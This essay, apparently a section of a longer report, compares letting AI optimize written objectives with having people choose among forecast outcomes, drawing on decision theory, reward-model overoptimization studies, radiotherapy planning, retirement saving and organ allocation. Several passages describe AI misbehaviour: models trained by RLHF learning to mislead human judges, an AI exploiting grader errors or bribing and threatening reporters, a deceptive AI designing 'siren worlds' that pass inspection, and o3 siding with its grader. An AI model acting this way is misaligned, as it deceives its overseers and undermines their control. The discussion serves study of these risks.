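People who overlook rare disasters make errors of this kind. A council that ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance sees Plan C as worth 80. Suppose a search finds a plan worth 81 with probability 0.999 and −1,000,000 with probability 0.001. The council would prefer it to Plan C, although its average value is about −919. If accepting a larger disaster lets a designer slightly improve the likely result, a long search for the best likely result will favor the plans with the largest disasters.

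### What a search does to a written objective

A written objective is a fixed function, so its errors are the same in every search. If it overrates plans that drain the river, it overrates all of them, and the AI can calculate any plan's score before anyone carries it out. The AI does not need to know about the error or intend to exploit it, because overrated plans rank highest anyway. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same process in AI training, where developers who over-optimize a measure increasingly select the models with the largest gap between the measure and the real goal.

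*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that people value. People always want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. If the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could have been used to score higher on the objective.

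Their main theorem states when this leaves people arbitrarily badly off. It needs two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both hold, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually lowers true utility to any chosen level or below, no matter which attributes the objective covers or how the AI searches.

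In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a world whose true value is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and an AI maximizes happiness alone, happiness reaches 4.25 and beauty falls to 0. A world that started with 3 of each loses 1.75 units of value.

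The example also shows why the lowest possible level matters. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would fall to about −96. The AI would give up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its objective doesn't penalize the loss of beauty.

Neth has two objections to the theorem's conditions. First, the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough, in which case optimization can even help. For example, with a lower limit of 0, a world that started with 2 of each attribute would gain 0.25. Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

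Neth therefore proposes weaker conditions. If every truly best state has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, optimizing the incomplete objective cannot reach the best result. If reducing some omitted attribute to its minimum would also always leave the world worse than it is today, optimization eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The second condition is plausible for a city whose objective omits the river, if no saving on water could make up for a dead river. These results concern the long run, and neither paper's general results show how much an AI can optimize an incomplete objective before the harm begins.

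Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss in their model. The AI can hold constant every attribute the objective omits, or people can keep revising the objective as the world changes, as long as the AI does not waste resources or change things faster than people can respond. Holding attributes constant is difficult in practice because the AI would have to protect things that nobody listed.

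Forecasts can also omit attributes that matter. If a council picks from a million plans by reading only their predicted cost and water quality, it puts the river at as much risk as it would by optimizing an objective that covers only those two attributes.

### When a human chooser pushes toward overlooked harms

Hudson claims that a person choosing among honest distributions does not push toward easily overlooked harms. This is nearly true if the menu is short and whoever drew it up ignored how appealing the plans were. When engineers propose four plans, the council overrates its pick by only 0.7 in the simple model, and nobody has searched for plans whose harms the council would miss. However, the pick's actual value is also only 0.7, compared with 3.4 for the best-looking of a million plans.

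Hudson's claim is much weaker when an AI chooses the options on the menu for their appeal. Suppose the AI can predict how the council would rate each of a million plans, and shows the council the top four. In the simple model, the council would overrate even the fourth plan by about 3.2 on average. The council cannot avoid that error by choosing carefully among the four, because the AI's search has already selected for plans the council overrates.

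People have one advantage over a written objective, because some of their errors vary from day to day and an AI cannot select for those. If half the variance in the council's errors is random in this way, an AI looking for the plan with the highest predicted rating can exploit only the consistent half. The council then overrates the plan it picks from a million by about 2.0 instead of 3.4, and the plan's true value rises from 3.4 to 4.0. But this advantage is limited, because many human errors are predictable. People overvalue certainty, react to wording and overlook rare disasters in ways that an AI could learn.

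Hudson's halving method, in which the person repeatedly keeps the half of the actions with the better forecast, also restores most of the pressure. For example, the council might be choosing among four plans that it would rate at 1, 7, 3 and 5. If the first two form one half, the honest forecast for that half describes the plan rated 7, because the council would choose that plan if it kept the half. The forecast for the other half describes the plan rated 5. The council therefore keeps the first half and chooses the plan rated 7, even if that plan's true value is 0.

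The same reasoning applies to a million actions. The person makes only about twenty comparisons, but the forecasts account for the choices the person would have made in all the branches the search never visits. If the person consistently misjudges some kinds of plan, the search finds the plan out of a million that looks best under those misjudgments. Random mistakes can also lead the search to a worse plan, but they do not favor any particular kind of harm.

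Hudson also proves that one comparison can be enough to find the action the person likes best out of the whole set. A predictor outside the zero-sum competition first forecasts which action the person will choose, and the person then compares that action with all the others taken together. A person who makes a single comparison may therefore select for their own errors as strongly as someone who ranks a million plans one by one.

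These theorems assume that the person's preferences between distributions are correct, so they guarantee the action that looks best to the person and don't cover cases where the person misreads a distribution. The person still gains from searching a million actions if their errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But if they tend to overrate plans with hidden disasters, the search may find the worst of those plans.

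### Judging forecasts or judging results

Plan C supports Oesterheld's view that people are easier to deceive when they judge distributions than when they judge the single outcome that occurs. A council that reads the forecast has to weigh a loss of 30,000 against a probability of 0.001. If people instead reward an AI according to how its recommendations turn out, they give it 80 for Plan C when all goes well and −30,000 when the disaster happens. The average reward is 49.92 for Plan C and 61 for Plan B, so an AI that estimates the probabilities correctly recommends Plan B even if nobody on the council can compare the two distributions.

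This works only if people can give a low enough grade. If the lowest possible grade is −100, the AI expects about 79.8 from Plan C and recommends it. The person grading must also survive the disaster and be able to report honestly afterward. Hudson's objection that an AI could bribe or threaten the person who reports the value applies here too. People judge a forecast, by contrast, before the AI's recommendation has changed anything.

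Hudson's competing predictors gain nothing when the person picks an appealing action, but an AI that proposes actions has an incentive to deceive if its reward depends on whether the person picks one of them. Oesterheld's warning therefore applies mainly to the system that proposes the actions. Even if an honest predictor describes every proposed plan accurately, another system may have proposed plans that people misread.

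Experiments show that people can also be poor judges of a single finished result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The tasks were reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. People recruited from a freelancing site and universities judged the answers of both versions. The training raised people's approval out of proportion to the number of correct answers, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The experiment shows that training can select for human error even when people judge finished work, but nobody in it judged forecasts, so it does not show which kind of judgment is easier to exploit.

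### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an extreme case of the danger of appealing options, in which people have forced an evil superintelligent AI to be honest. They ask it to design future worlds, then they inspect the designs and create the one they like best. The AI can choose only which worlds to show them, so it can design a "siren world" that passes every inspection but hides terrible suffering in details that no inspector reaches.

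Armstrong then removed the evil AI from the scenario. Siren worlds exist among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a search for the most appealing future could find one. It could also find a "marketing world", which hides nothing on purpose but impresses an inspector as much as any possible world could. Extra checks would not solve this, because the search would then select for worlds that pass those checks as well.

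Armstrong's remedy is to search less. In a discussion of the idea, he supposed that 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive, and that any deceptive world included in the search would look better than all the others.

| Worlds searched at random | Expected acceptable worlds | Expected deceptive worlds | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | An unacceptable world |
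| 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 10⁻¹⁹ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | 100 | A deceptive world |

Armstrong suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds, enough to find an acceptable one with almost no risk of a deceptive one. Another participant proposed taking the first world that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed this was better. With these numbers, that world would be deceptive about once in 10²⁰ searches. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share of options, use a similar idea.

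People could also limit the search to a few realistic decisions. Armstrong's example has 25 yes-or-no decisions, which lead to about 33 million possible futures. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, assuming that none of the decisions switches on an AI that aims to impress the inspectors.

One commenter objected that a random part of the possible worlds should contain the same proportion of deceptive ones as the whole. Armstrong answered that the proportion matters less than whether the search includes even one deceptive world, because the top-ranked world is the one chosen. The commenter then asked why the most appealing world should be worse than a typical acceptable one. If appeal and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, picking the most appealing should give an average result, and inspection criteria that partly track people's values should do somewhat better.

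Armstrong replied that appeal competes with real value. A world full of puppets that always act happy can score higher on a test of happiness than a world of free people who are happy but do not constantly display it. Independent, heavy-tailed errors give the commenter's average result, while errors that are largest for bad worlds give Armstrong's. The omitted-attributes theorem supports Armstrong's position where looking good uses up resources that would otherwise make the world good. But Armstrong's proportions are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. A capable AI would also not draw its plans at random, so limiting the number of plans it shows would not necessarily limit how much it searches to find them.

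In 2022 Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued more broadly that an AI built to find plans that some grader rates highly has a reason to find the grader's mistakes, whether the grader is a person, a model of a person or a written utility function. Similarly, a child who cares only about a parent's verdict, and not about doing well at school, gains by fooling the parent. On this view, developers should try to give an AI good values directly instead of having it search for high ratings.

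The objection applies to both designs, so it does not favor either. It is weaker when the search is short, because an imperfect grader can still choose well among four plans. A predictor that is not rewarded for people's choices also has no incentive to fool them, although someone who searches its forecasts can still select for errors. Turner's alternative has a problem too, because developers need to check that training has produced the intended values. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that training can instead produce a model that cares about its rating.

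### How far developers can push a learned objective

Gao and colleagues measured how far an imperfect objective can be optimized before the results get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true value. They then trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher, and used the small models' scores as the objective. All the models were from the GPT-3 generation.

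In the simplest test, a language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked its favorite. As n increased, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

Here, d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. That measure is roughly ln n − 1. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for searches of up to 60,000.

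The formula implies that the decline is slow for this kind of search. If the true score peaked at 1,000 answers, it would return to its starting value at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data helped, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. The true score would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normal, so the fall also shows that they were not.

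Later work found the same pattern when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true value and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

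Neither study gave a clear rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers collect M comparisons between pairs of options, and a share p of the options is relevant to the decision. K is the distance from ordinary behavior that Gao and colleagues used, before taking the square root. The expected gain in true value is then at most

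σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The gain therefore stops growing when either the search or the data runs out. If every option is relevant, the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 100 comparisons, 4.5 with 10,000 and 5.4 with a million. These limits hold whether people's answers are always right or partly random.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results and fit much better than rules in which the gain grows with the number of comparisons or its square root. Aouad and colleagues also describe a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimizing an objective over a large space of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

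The rule can help decide how far an AI should search when a council has taught it an objective by answering questions. After 100 comparisons, the council's maximum expected gain is the same whether the AI searches about 550 plans or a million. The longer search adds no guaranteed benefit, and it could leave the city with a worse plan if the errors resemble those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This limit applies when the analyst fixes the questions in advance, so the council might do better if the analyst based each question on the council's earlier answers.

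## Fields where both designs have been tried

Hospitals and pension plans have used versions of both designs for years. In radiotherapy, a computer can optimize the goals a planner writes down, or it can show a physician the doses different plans would deliver. Retirement savers can pick funds, accept a portfolio an adviser recommends, or compare the incomes different portfolios would probably pay.

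### Two ways to plan radiotherapy

Radiation kills tumors but also damages the organs around them. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a machine sends beams from several directions and varies the strength across each beam. A plan that spares the rectum may give more radiation to the bladder or too little to the edge of the tumor, so someone has to decide which trade-off to accept.

In the older method, a planner writes a penalty f for missing each dose goal and gives each penalty a weight w. The computer then finds the plan with the lowest total:

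w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

This is a form of delegation. Planners cannot tell in advance which weights will produce which doses, and a small change in one weight can alter the whole plan, so they adjust the weights and rerun the calculation until the result looks acceptable. The physician often first sees the doses when the plan is ready for approval.

In Pareto navigation, the computer solves the problem with many different sets of weights. The results are a sample of the Pareto set, the plans in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. A person then moves a slider for each goal and watches the predicted doses change. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) used software that prepares between n + 1 and about 4n plans for n goals and mixes them to produce plans in between. In an equal mixture of two plans, each piece of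 tissue gets the average of its two doses. The usual penalties are convex, so an equal mixture's penalty is never higher than the average of the two plans' penalties.

When the penalties and limits are convex, every plan in the Pareto set is also the best plan for some set of weights, so the older method can reach every plan that navigation can. Navigation lets people find the right weights by looking at doses instead of guessing. It still needs part of the written objective, because someone must list the goals and limits before the computer can prepare any plans.

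### Which plans physicians preferred

In several experiments, physicians compared two plans for the same patient.

| Comparison | Patients | Physicians' preference |
|---|---|---|
| A physician's navigation or a planner's weights | 10 | The navigated plan every time |
| Novices' navigation or experienced planners' weights | 20 | Weights 60%, navigation 40% |
| Physicians' navigation or dosimetrists' navigation | 22 | Dosimetrists 12, physicians 5, no preference 5 |
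| A fixed list of priorities or a manual plan | 20 (33 comparisons) | The list 32 times, the manual plan once |

In 2012, David Craft and colleagues reported the best result for navigation, in ten patients with brain or pancreatic tumors. Planning took 12 minutes on average instead of 135, although the physician's time rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6. In blind comparisons, the navigated plan was preferred all ten times, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand.

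Navigation also let beginners make plans almost as good as those of experts. Three people with no experience of this kind of planning made plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer, in about 43 minutes each. Planners with at least five years' experience took about 205 minutes with the older method. Two oncologists who did not know who had made each plan gave the beginners' plans an average of 3.6 out of 5 and the experts' plans 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

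When comparing plans side by side, the oncologists leaned toward the experts' plans, partly because some of the novices' plans gave too little radiation to the target area near the salivary glands. Moving the sliders slightly would have produced different plans, but no oncologist took part in the navigation. The novices' plans also gave slightly more radiation to some of the tissues involved in swallowing, which had no slider. This is a mild version of the problem with incomplete objectives, because someone navigating can only choose among plans that the listed goals produced.

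Müller and colleagues tested whether physicians should do the navigation themselves. Dosimetrists, the specialists who normally design treatments, had already used navigation to make plans for 22 patients. Physicians then navigated new plans for the same patients. Two weeks later, the physicians compared each pair of plans without knowing which was their own, and they picked the dosimetrist's plan 12 times and their own 5 times. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 14% of the time, and a second physician who reviewed the prostate plans preferred the physicians' versions by 5 to 3. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dosimetrists navigate better, but it also provides no evidence that people who choose an outcome will still prefer it when they see it again.

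The physicians made different trade-offs. Their prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses, while their brain plans gave higher maximum doses to the brainstem. In one brain case, the physician prioritized treating the tumor over a hard limit on the brainstem dose that dosimetrists usually respect. If the physician was right, the written limit was a specification error, and a computer that enforced it would have produced a worse plan. Nobody treated patients with these plans, so the experiment doesn't show which trade-off was better.

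*Multicriteria optimization for volumetric-modulated arc therapy by decomposition into a fluence-based relaxation* (Bokrantz, 2012) applied navigation to arc therapy, in which the machine rotates around the patient while the beam is on. In four cases, the navigated and conventional plans gave healthy organs almost the same doses, except for the kidneys in one case. But Bokrantz had steered each navigated plan toward the trade-off in the conventional one. The comparison therefore shows only that navigation can match conventional quality, not that it helps planners find a better trade-off.

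### A written list that beat manual planning

The strongest evidence for delegation in radiotherapy comes from *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (Voet, Dirkx and colleagues, 2013). The paper's program, iCycle, follows a "wish-list" of hard limits and ranked goals. It takes the goals in order and improves the plan on each one as far as it can without worsening the results on higher-ranked goals. It produces a single plan, with no sliders and no adjustment for the individual patient.

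For 20 patients with head and neck cancer, the treating physician compared the iCycle plan with a dosimetrist's manual plan and chose one for treatment. The dosimetrists had tuned their goals and limits for each patient, and did not know in advance whether their plan would be compared with a computer's. Physicians chose the iCycle plan in 32 of 33 comparisons, mainly because it spared most of the critical organs better. The iCycle plan also covered the target better in 15 of the 20 patients.

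Navigation and the wish-list both beat manual planning decisively, so the weak point may be hand-tuned weights rather than written objectives in general. People writing a wish-list rank goals by priority, which is probably easier than setting an exact exchange rate between organs. They can also test one list on many patients before relying on it, whereas a manual planner has to find new weights for each patient. This fits the earlier argument that delegation works best for frequent, similar decisions.

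However, iCycle also chose the beam directions, while the dosimetrists set theirs by hand, and this may explain part of its advantage. None of these experiments produced both a navigated plan and a wish-list plan for the same patients. Craft's ten wins and iCycle's 32 also involved different cancers and different manual planners, so comparing them cannot show which method is better.

Later versions of iCycle also use the consistency of a written list to compare treatment techniques. Kong, Huiskes and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy*, used the same wish-list to compare ways of delivering proton beams to ten patients with throat cancer, so that no planner's preferences could favor one technique. Compared with beams from four directions, beams from 36 lowered the summed predicted risks of moderate dry mouth and swallowing problems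 by 6.1 percentage points. If people had navigated each plan, they might have changed their minds about the trade-offs along the way, which could have caused some of that difference.

A fixed rule can also leave work for people. The tool in Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only and whole-pelvis treatment*, prepares a set of Pareto plans but skips the navigation and takes the plan that gives every goal equal emphasis. Four dosimetrists each rated ten of its prostate plans. Of the 40 ratings, 33 (82.5%) were "acceptable", but only 10 of those accepted the plan as it was. The other 23 called for changes to suit a physician's preferences. One dosimetrist would have used four of the ten plans unchanged, and another would have used none.

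The hospitals then piloted the tool with 41 patients, and dosimetrists needed a median of 10 minutes to refine its plans. Equal emphasis was therefore a good starting point for a common cancer, but no single rule could satisfy physicians who had different priorities.

### When patients get a different dose from the preview

The doses on the screen during navigation are forecasts and can be wrong. Many systems first calculate an ideal pattern of beam strengths, using a fast approximation of the dose. The machine then moves metal leaves in and out of the beam to reproduce that pattern, but it cannot do so exactly. A slower, more accurate calculation shows the dose the patient would actually receive.

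According to Huang and colleagues, this conversion often makes a plan worse, and nobody can predict how much or where while the computer is preparing the Pareto plans. In their whole-pelvis plans, an excess dose systematically appeared between the lymph nodes on either side, and the tool needed an extra round of optimization to control it. In some of the novices' head and neck plans, conversion reduced the dose to the target and increased the dose to healthy organs, so the novices had weighed the trade-off carefully but with an inaccurate forecast.

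If some plans lose more in conversion than others, a planner who chooses the best-looking plan will also tend to choose one whose preview is too optimistic. Planners who use weights can face a similar loss, because their software may also optimize with an approximate dose. But the loss undermines navigation's main advantage, which is that people see what they are choosing.

There are two ways to reduce the problem. Müller and colleagues let physicians navigate among plans that already accounted for the metal leaves, which makes the preview more accurate. Bokrantz had people navigate twice. They first chose among ideal beam patterns, and after the computer had converted the result and fixed the leaf positions, they could adjust the trade-off again using accurate doses. A council could similarly ask for a new forecast once engineers had turned its preferred water plan into a detailed design,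 and vote again before construction.

Even an accurate dose preview differs from the forecasts in the choice design. If a graph shows that 30% of the rectum will receive at least a certain dose, the 30% is a share of the tissue, not a probability. The whole pattern of doses will occur, so the physician is comparing one fairly predictable result with another. Often no display shows the chance that those doses will injure the patient, and the physician has to judge it separately.

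The experiments are also small. The comparisons of navigation had 4 to 22 patients, and most of the experiments measured physicians' approval and predicted doses rather than what happened to patients. They support showing people outcomes before fixing the weights, but provide little evidence on whether people can choose well between lotteries.

### Savers who preferred another portfolio

Retirement saving is a closer match, because every portfolio leads to a probability distribution of future income. But savers usually choose funds without seeing the distribution those funds will produce, which makes funds similar to the weights in radiotherapy. Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008), in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, calculated that a plan with ten funds offers more than 160 million possible decisions, even if savers can split their money only in steps of 5% and choose among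 16 contribution levels. They cite a survey in which most university employees had spent less than an hour deciding.

In *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, Benartzi and Thaler (2002) tested whether people liked the results of their own choices. They projected the range of retirement income from each saver's portfolio and from the median portfolio of other savers in the same plan. According to Logue's (2003) summary under the same title, employees surveyed at the University of California, Los Angeles, also saw the projection for the average portfolio and did not know which of the three was their own. Of these employees, 62% liked the median portfolio best, and only 21% preferred their own.

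A second survey, at a health company, covered employees who had turned down a portfolio recommended by a consulting firm and chosen their own. When they compared the projected results, 61% preferred the recommended portfolio. The consultants had based it on simple facts such as age, without asking how much risk each person wanted, so most of these employees judged a crude form of delegation better than their own choice of funds.

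Benartzi and Thaler favor the explanation that savers made mistakes when they first chose, because they did not understand the investments or their own preferences well enough. Some savers may instead have changed their minds since enrolling, or never updated an old portfolio. In each case, their choice of funds was a poor guide to which distribution they wanted when surveyed.

The survey answers may depend on which other options people saw. Andrea Lippi, in *Judgment and Decision Making* (Volume 9, Number 1, 2014), describes another test by Benartzi and Thaler, in which people chose among investments ranging from A, the safest, to D, the riskiest.

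| Menu | Share who preferred C to B |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 29% |
| B and C | 39% |
| B, C and D | 54% |

Option C was most popular when it was in the middle. Lippi found a similar pattern among 1.7 million members of Italian pension funds. Of those who made an active choice, 67% picked a low-risk option when it was the middle of five, but 35% did when it was one of four. The funds served different groups of workers, so the menu may not explain the whole gap. But a preference for middle options could also have affected the first survey, because savers with unusually risky or cautious portfolios would have seen their own as the extreme option. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people choose funds badly than that the median portfolio is right for them.

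### Building a distribution by hand

Goldstein and colleagues went further and let people design the distribution they wanted. Their Distribution Builder shows 100 markers, each standing for a 1% chance. The user drags them to rows that represent retirement income, from 0% to 200% of pre-retirement income. Then 99 markers disappear one by one at random, and the last one shows the income the user would receive.

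A budget stops people from putting every marker in the top row. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a bad market and a good one, and a unit of income costs 0.6 in the bad market and 0.4 in the good one. A budget of 75 buys an income of 75 in both. Giving up 10 units in the bad market saves 6, which buys 15 more in the good one. The saver then gets either 65 or 90, which raises the average from 75 to 77.5. The Distribution Builder works the same way with 100 prices, based on a model of what each distribution would cost in financial markets. Savers can therefore raise their average income only by accepting some risk.

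The chosen distribution also reveals the saver's utility function, so the saver doesn't have to state it. If someone has chosen the best distribution they can afford, the value of a little more income at each marker, u′(o), must be proportional to that marker's price, s. A common assumption in finance is that u′(o) = o^(−α), where a higher α means more caution. The saver who chose 65 and 90 has an α of about 1.25, because (90/65)^1.25 is roughly the ratio of the two prices, 0.6/0.4. The median α in the experiments was 6.1. In the two-market example, a saver with that α would choose about 73 and 78.

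In the first experiment, 152 Americans who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years each built two distributions from a blank screen, and did so again a year later. Their choices were fairly stable within a session but much less so over the year. The two measures of risk tolerance had a correlation of 0.70 in the first session and 0.80 in the second, but the correlation between years was only 0.43, or 0.58 among people with at least $25,000 in savings. People also seemed to become more cautious with practice, since the median α rose from 4.3 for the first distribution to 8.3 for the fourth.

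Goldstein and colleagues then checked whether the Distribution Builder could predict other choices. Participants saw the distributions of seven ready-made portfolios, with 0% to 60% in stocks, and picked the one they wanted for their own retirement. Their earlier or later results from the Distribution Builder helped predict this choice, even after the researchers controlled for age, income, gender and two risk questionnaires. But those results explained only about 3% to 20% of the variation in people's choices, depending on the years compared. The distributions therefore reflected something real about people's preferences, but the link was too weak for software to choose a portfolio from them alone.

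People who choose outcomes directly can still take their goal from whoever designed the display. The Distribution Builder's instructions described 75% of previous income as a typical goal, and the screen highlighted that row. The highest peak was at 75% in 55% of the distributions. This was also the income that people could get without risk, so some of them may simply have wanted safety. In another version, the safe income was 60% and the suggested goal was still 75%, and the combined distributions peaked at both 60% and 75%.

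The experiments did find differences among participants that a single written objective would miss. The standard financial advice to keep a fixed share in stocks suits people whose preferences follow the formula for α. Many participants built distributions shaped roughly like the ones this advice produces. Others put far more markers at 75% than the formula predicts, as if falling below the goal mattered especially to them. An adviser who applied the standard formula to everyone would give this second group distributions they had not asked for.

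None of these experiments included a group that chose funds, so they cannot show that people who build distributions end up with better portfolios. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that savers start with an ideal distribution in mind. They see the tool as helping people form a preference by exploring trade-offs, and suggest that repeated practice could work like a flight simulator. On that view, the change in people's answers over a year might be a sign of learning, but it could equally mean that many people still did not know what they wanted.

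## Designs that combine choice and objective

In Goldstein and colleagues' experiments, savers chose an outcome distribution, and the researchers worked out a utility function from it. Several other designs also divide a decision between people's choices and a written objective, and each leaves a different human error uncorrected.

| Design | The person supplies | The machine searches | Error that remains |
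|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on a few cases, then automate | Choices among outcomes for sample cases | Actions for each new case | Bad choices on the samples, repeated in every later case |
| Choose a rule by its simulated results | A choice among forecasts for a whole population | Possible rules | Trust in a faulty simulation |
| Learn utilities from lottery choices | Answers to a few questions | Possible questions, then the options | Mistakes that recur from answer to answer |
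| Write, inspect and revise | An objective and corrections to it | Plans inside a simulation | Harms that nobody notices in the results |
| Set limits, then choose | Limits or a rough objective, then the final pick | All the options, to find a short list | Omissions from the limits, and misreadings of the plans left |
| Sample from the better options | An objective, a set of ordinary options and a cutoff | The ordinary options | Flaws that are common among ordinary options |

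### Choosing on a few cases, then automating

Someone normally has to repeat navigation for every patient, and in Craft's experiment it took more of the physician's time than the older method. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024) had people navigate for a few patients and reused the resulting weights for the other patients.

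Their software gives fixed weights to the mandatory goals, such as a sufficient dose to the target. For the remaining goals, such as sparing the rectum, an operator chooses the best balance by navigation instead of writing the weights, and the software stores the weights that produced it. For each new patient, the software keeps adjusting the optimization so that the balance stays roughly the same.

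To check whether a choice carries over to other patients, the researchers chose two different balances for one patient. Switching between them changed the average dose to that patient's rectum by 7.4 gray, the unit of radiation dose. In nine other patients, the same switch changed the average rectal dose by a mean of 8.7 gray.

Two hospitals then each supplied 30 past prostate cancer cases, 10 for calibration and 20 for testing. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital compared the automatic plan with the plan their hospital had used, without knowing which was which. The oncologists preferred the automatic plan in 31 of the 40 test cases and the manual plan in 3, and rated the two equal in the other 6. The result does not show how much navigation contributed, because the automatic planner also optimizes more consistently than a person who adjusts weights by hand.

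Operators can weigh only a few trade-offs at once. The software uses three to five settings for each trade-off and prepares a plan for every combination. With five settings each, four trade-offs need 625 plans and five need 3,125. Wheeler and colleagues therefore usually navigate fewer than five together and handle the rest in later rounds. This works if the trade-offs in different rounds hardly affect one another, which was true of many of theirs.

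Any misjudgment during calibration affects every later plan. Both hospitals chose settings close to their existing practice and gave up further reductions in the rectum dose. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this choice to caution about changing a whole treatment at once. Using a single set of weights also assumes that one balance suits all patients, and they recommend testing this against navigation for each patient.

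A council could use the same method for reservoir releases. It could choose among predicted outcomes for ten past droughts and let software apply the weights inferred from its choices every week. But if the dam held in all ten droughts, those choices would provide no information about how the council values a dam failure.

### Choosing a rule by its simulated results

The committee that sets policy for donated lungs in the United States chooses one rule for all patients. The rule ranks patients by a score:

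score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × proximity + w₃ × pediatric + …

Committees cannot tell from the weights who will live or die under the rule, so they rely on simulations. They have usually picked weights, simulated the results, revised the weights and tried again. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues report in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that committees simulated more than 30 options for kidneys over about a decade.

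*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard where users first set targets for the outcomes, and an optimizer then finds weights for the allocation policy that meet them. In one example, the goal was the fewest deaths with a median travel distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no drop in the transplant rate for young children. The resulting rule met both limits and cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

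The lung committee also studied how the results changed with each weight. When proximity made up less than 10% of the score, lungs traveled further but few additional patients survived. Above 10%, deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%. When the tradeoff changes this sharply at one weight, a committee can choose that weight without deciding how much extra travel is justified to save a life. For blood type, the researchers compared 10,000 randomly generated rules, and the committee used the results to justify a low weight of 5%.

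The rule took effect in March 2023. One simulation had projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list and another 40%, but a mistake about blood type was the more serious problem. Patients with type O blood can receive only type O lungs. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) explains that the simulation had let them receive lungs from any donor. The simulation predicted a higher transplant rate for these patients, but their transplants fell by 10% in the first three months, from 308 to 276.

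Given that forecast, a low weight for blood type was a reasonable choice. Routine monitoring exposed the mistake, which a more careful comparison of the simulated outcomes would not have done. In September 2023, the transplant network raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5 out of 100, and the transplant rate for these patients then rose by 29%. Lyden and colleagues estimate that using the corrected score from the start would have given type O patients about 58 more transplants in six and a half months, without changing total deaths on the waiting list. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network estimated these patients lost 35 transplants, while researchers at the University of Colorado estimated 138.

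The network could correct its rule within seven months because hundreds of transplants had revealed the problem, but a city that had built the wrong reservoir could not correct its choice that way.

Faster simulation makes this kind of error more dangerous because testing more rules makes it more likely that the chosen rule scores well due to the simulator's mistakes. For kidneys, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes cutting the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, which let the researchers test thousands of rules.

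### Learning a utility function from a few lottery choices

In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed a way to learn a person's utility function by asking few questions. The software starts with a probability for each utility function the person might have. It asks the question whose answer should most improve the final decision, updates the probabilities, and repeats until further questions would not be worth the effort.

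Suppose the software has a complete description of the council's values except for how bad the council considers the disaster in Plan C. It assigns equal probability to values of −15,000 and −30,000. Plan C averages 64.9 with the first value and 49.9 with the second, or 57.4 overall, so the software would pick Plan B, at 61.

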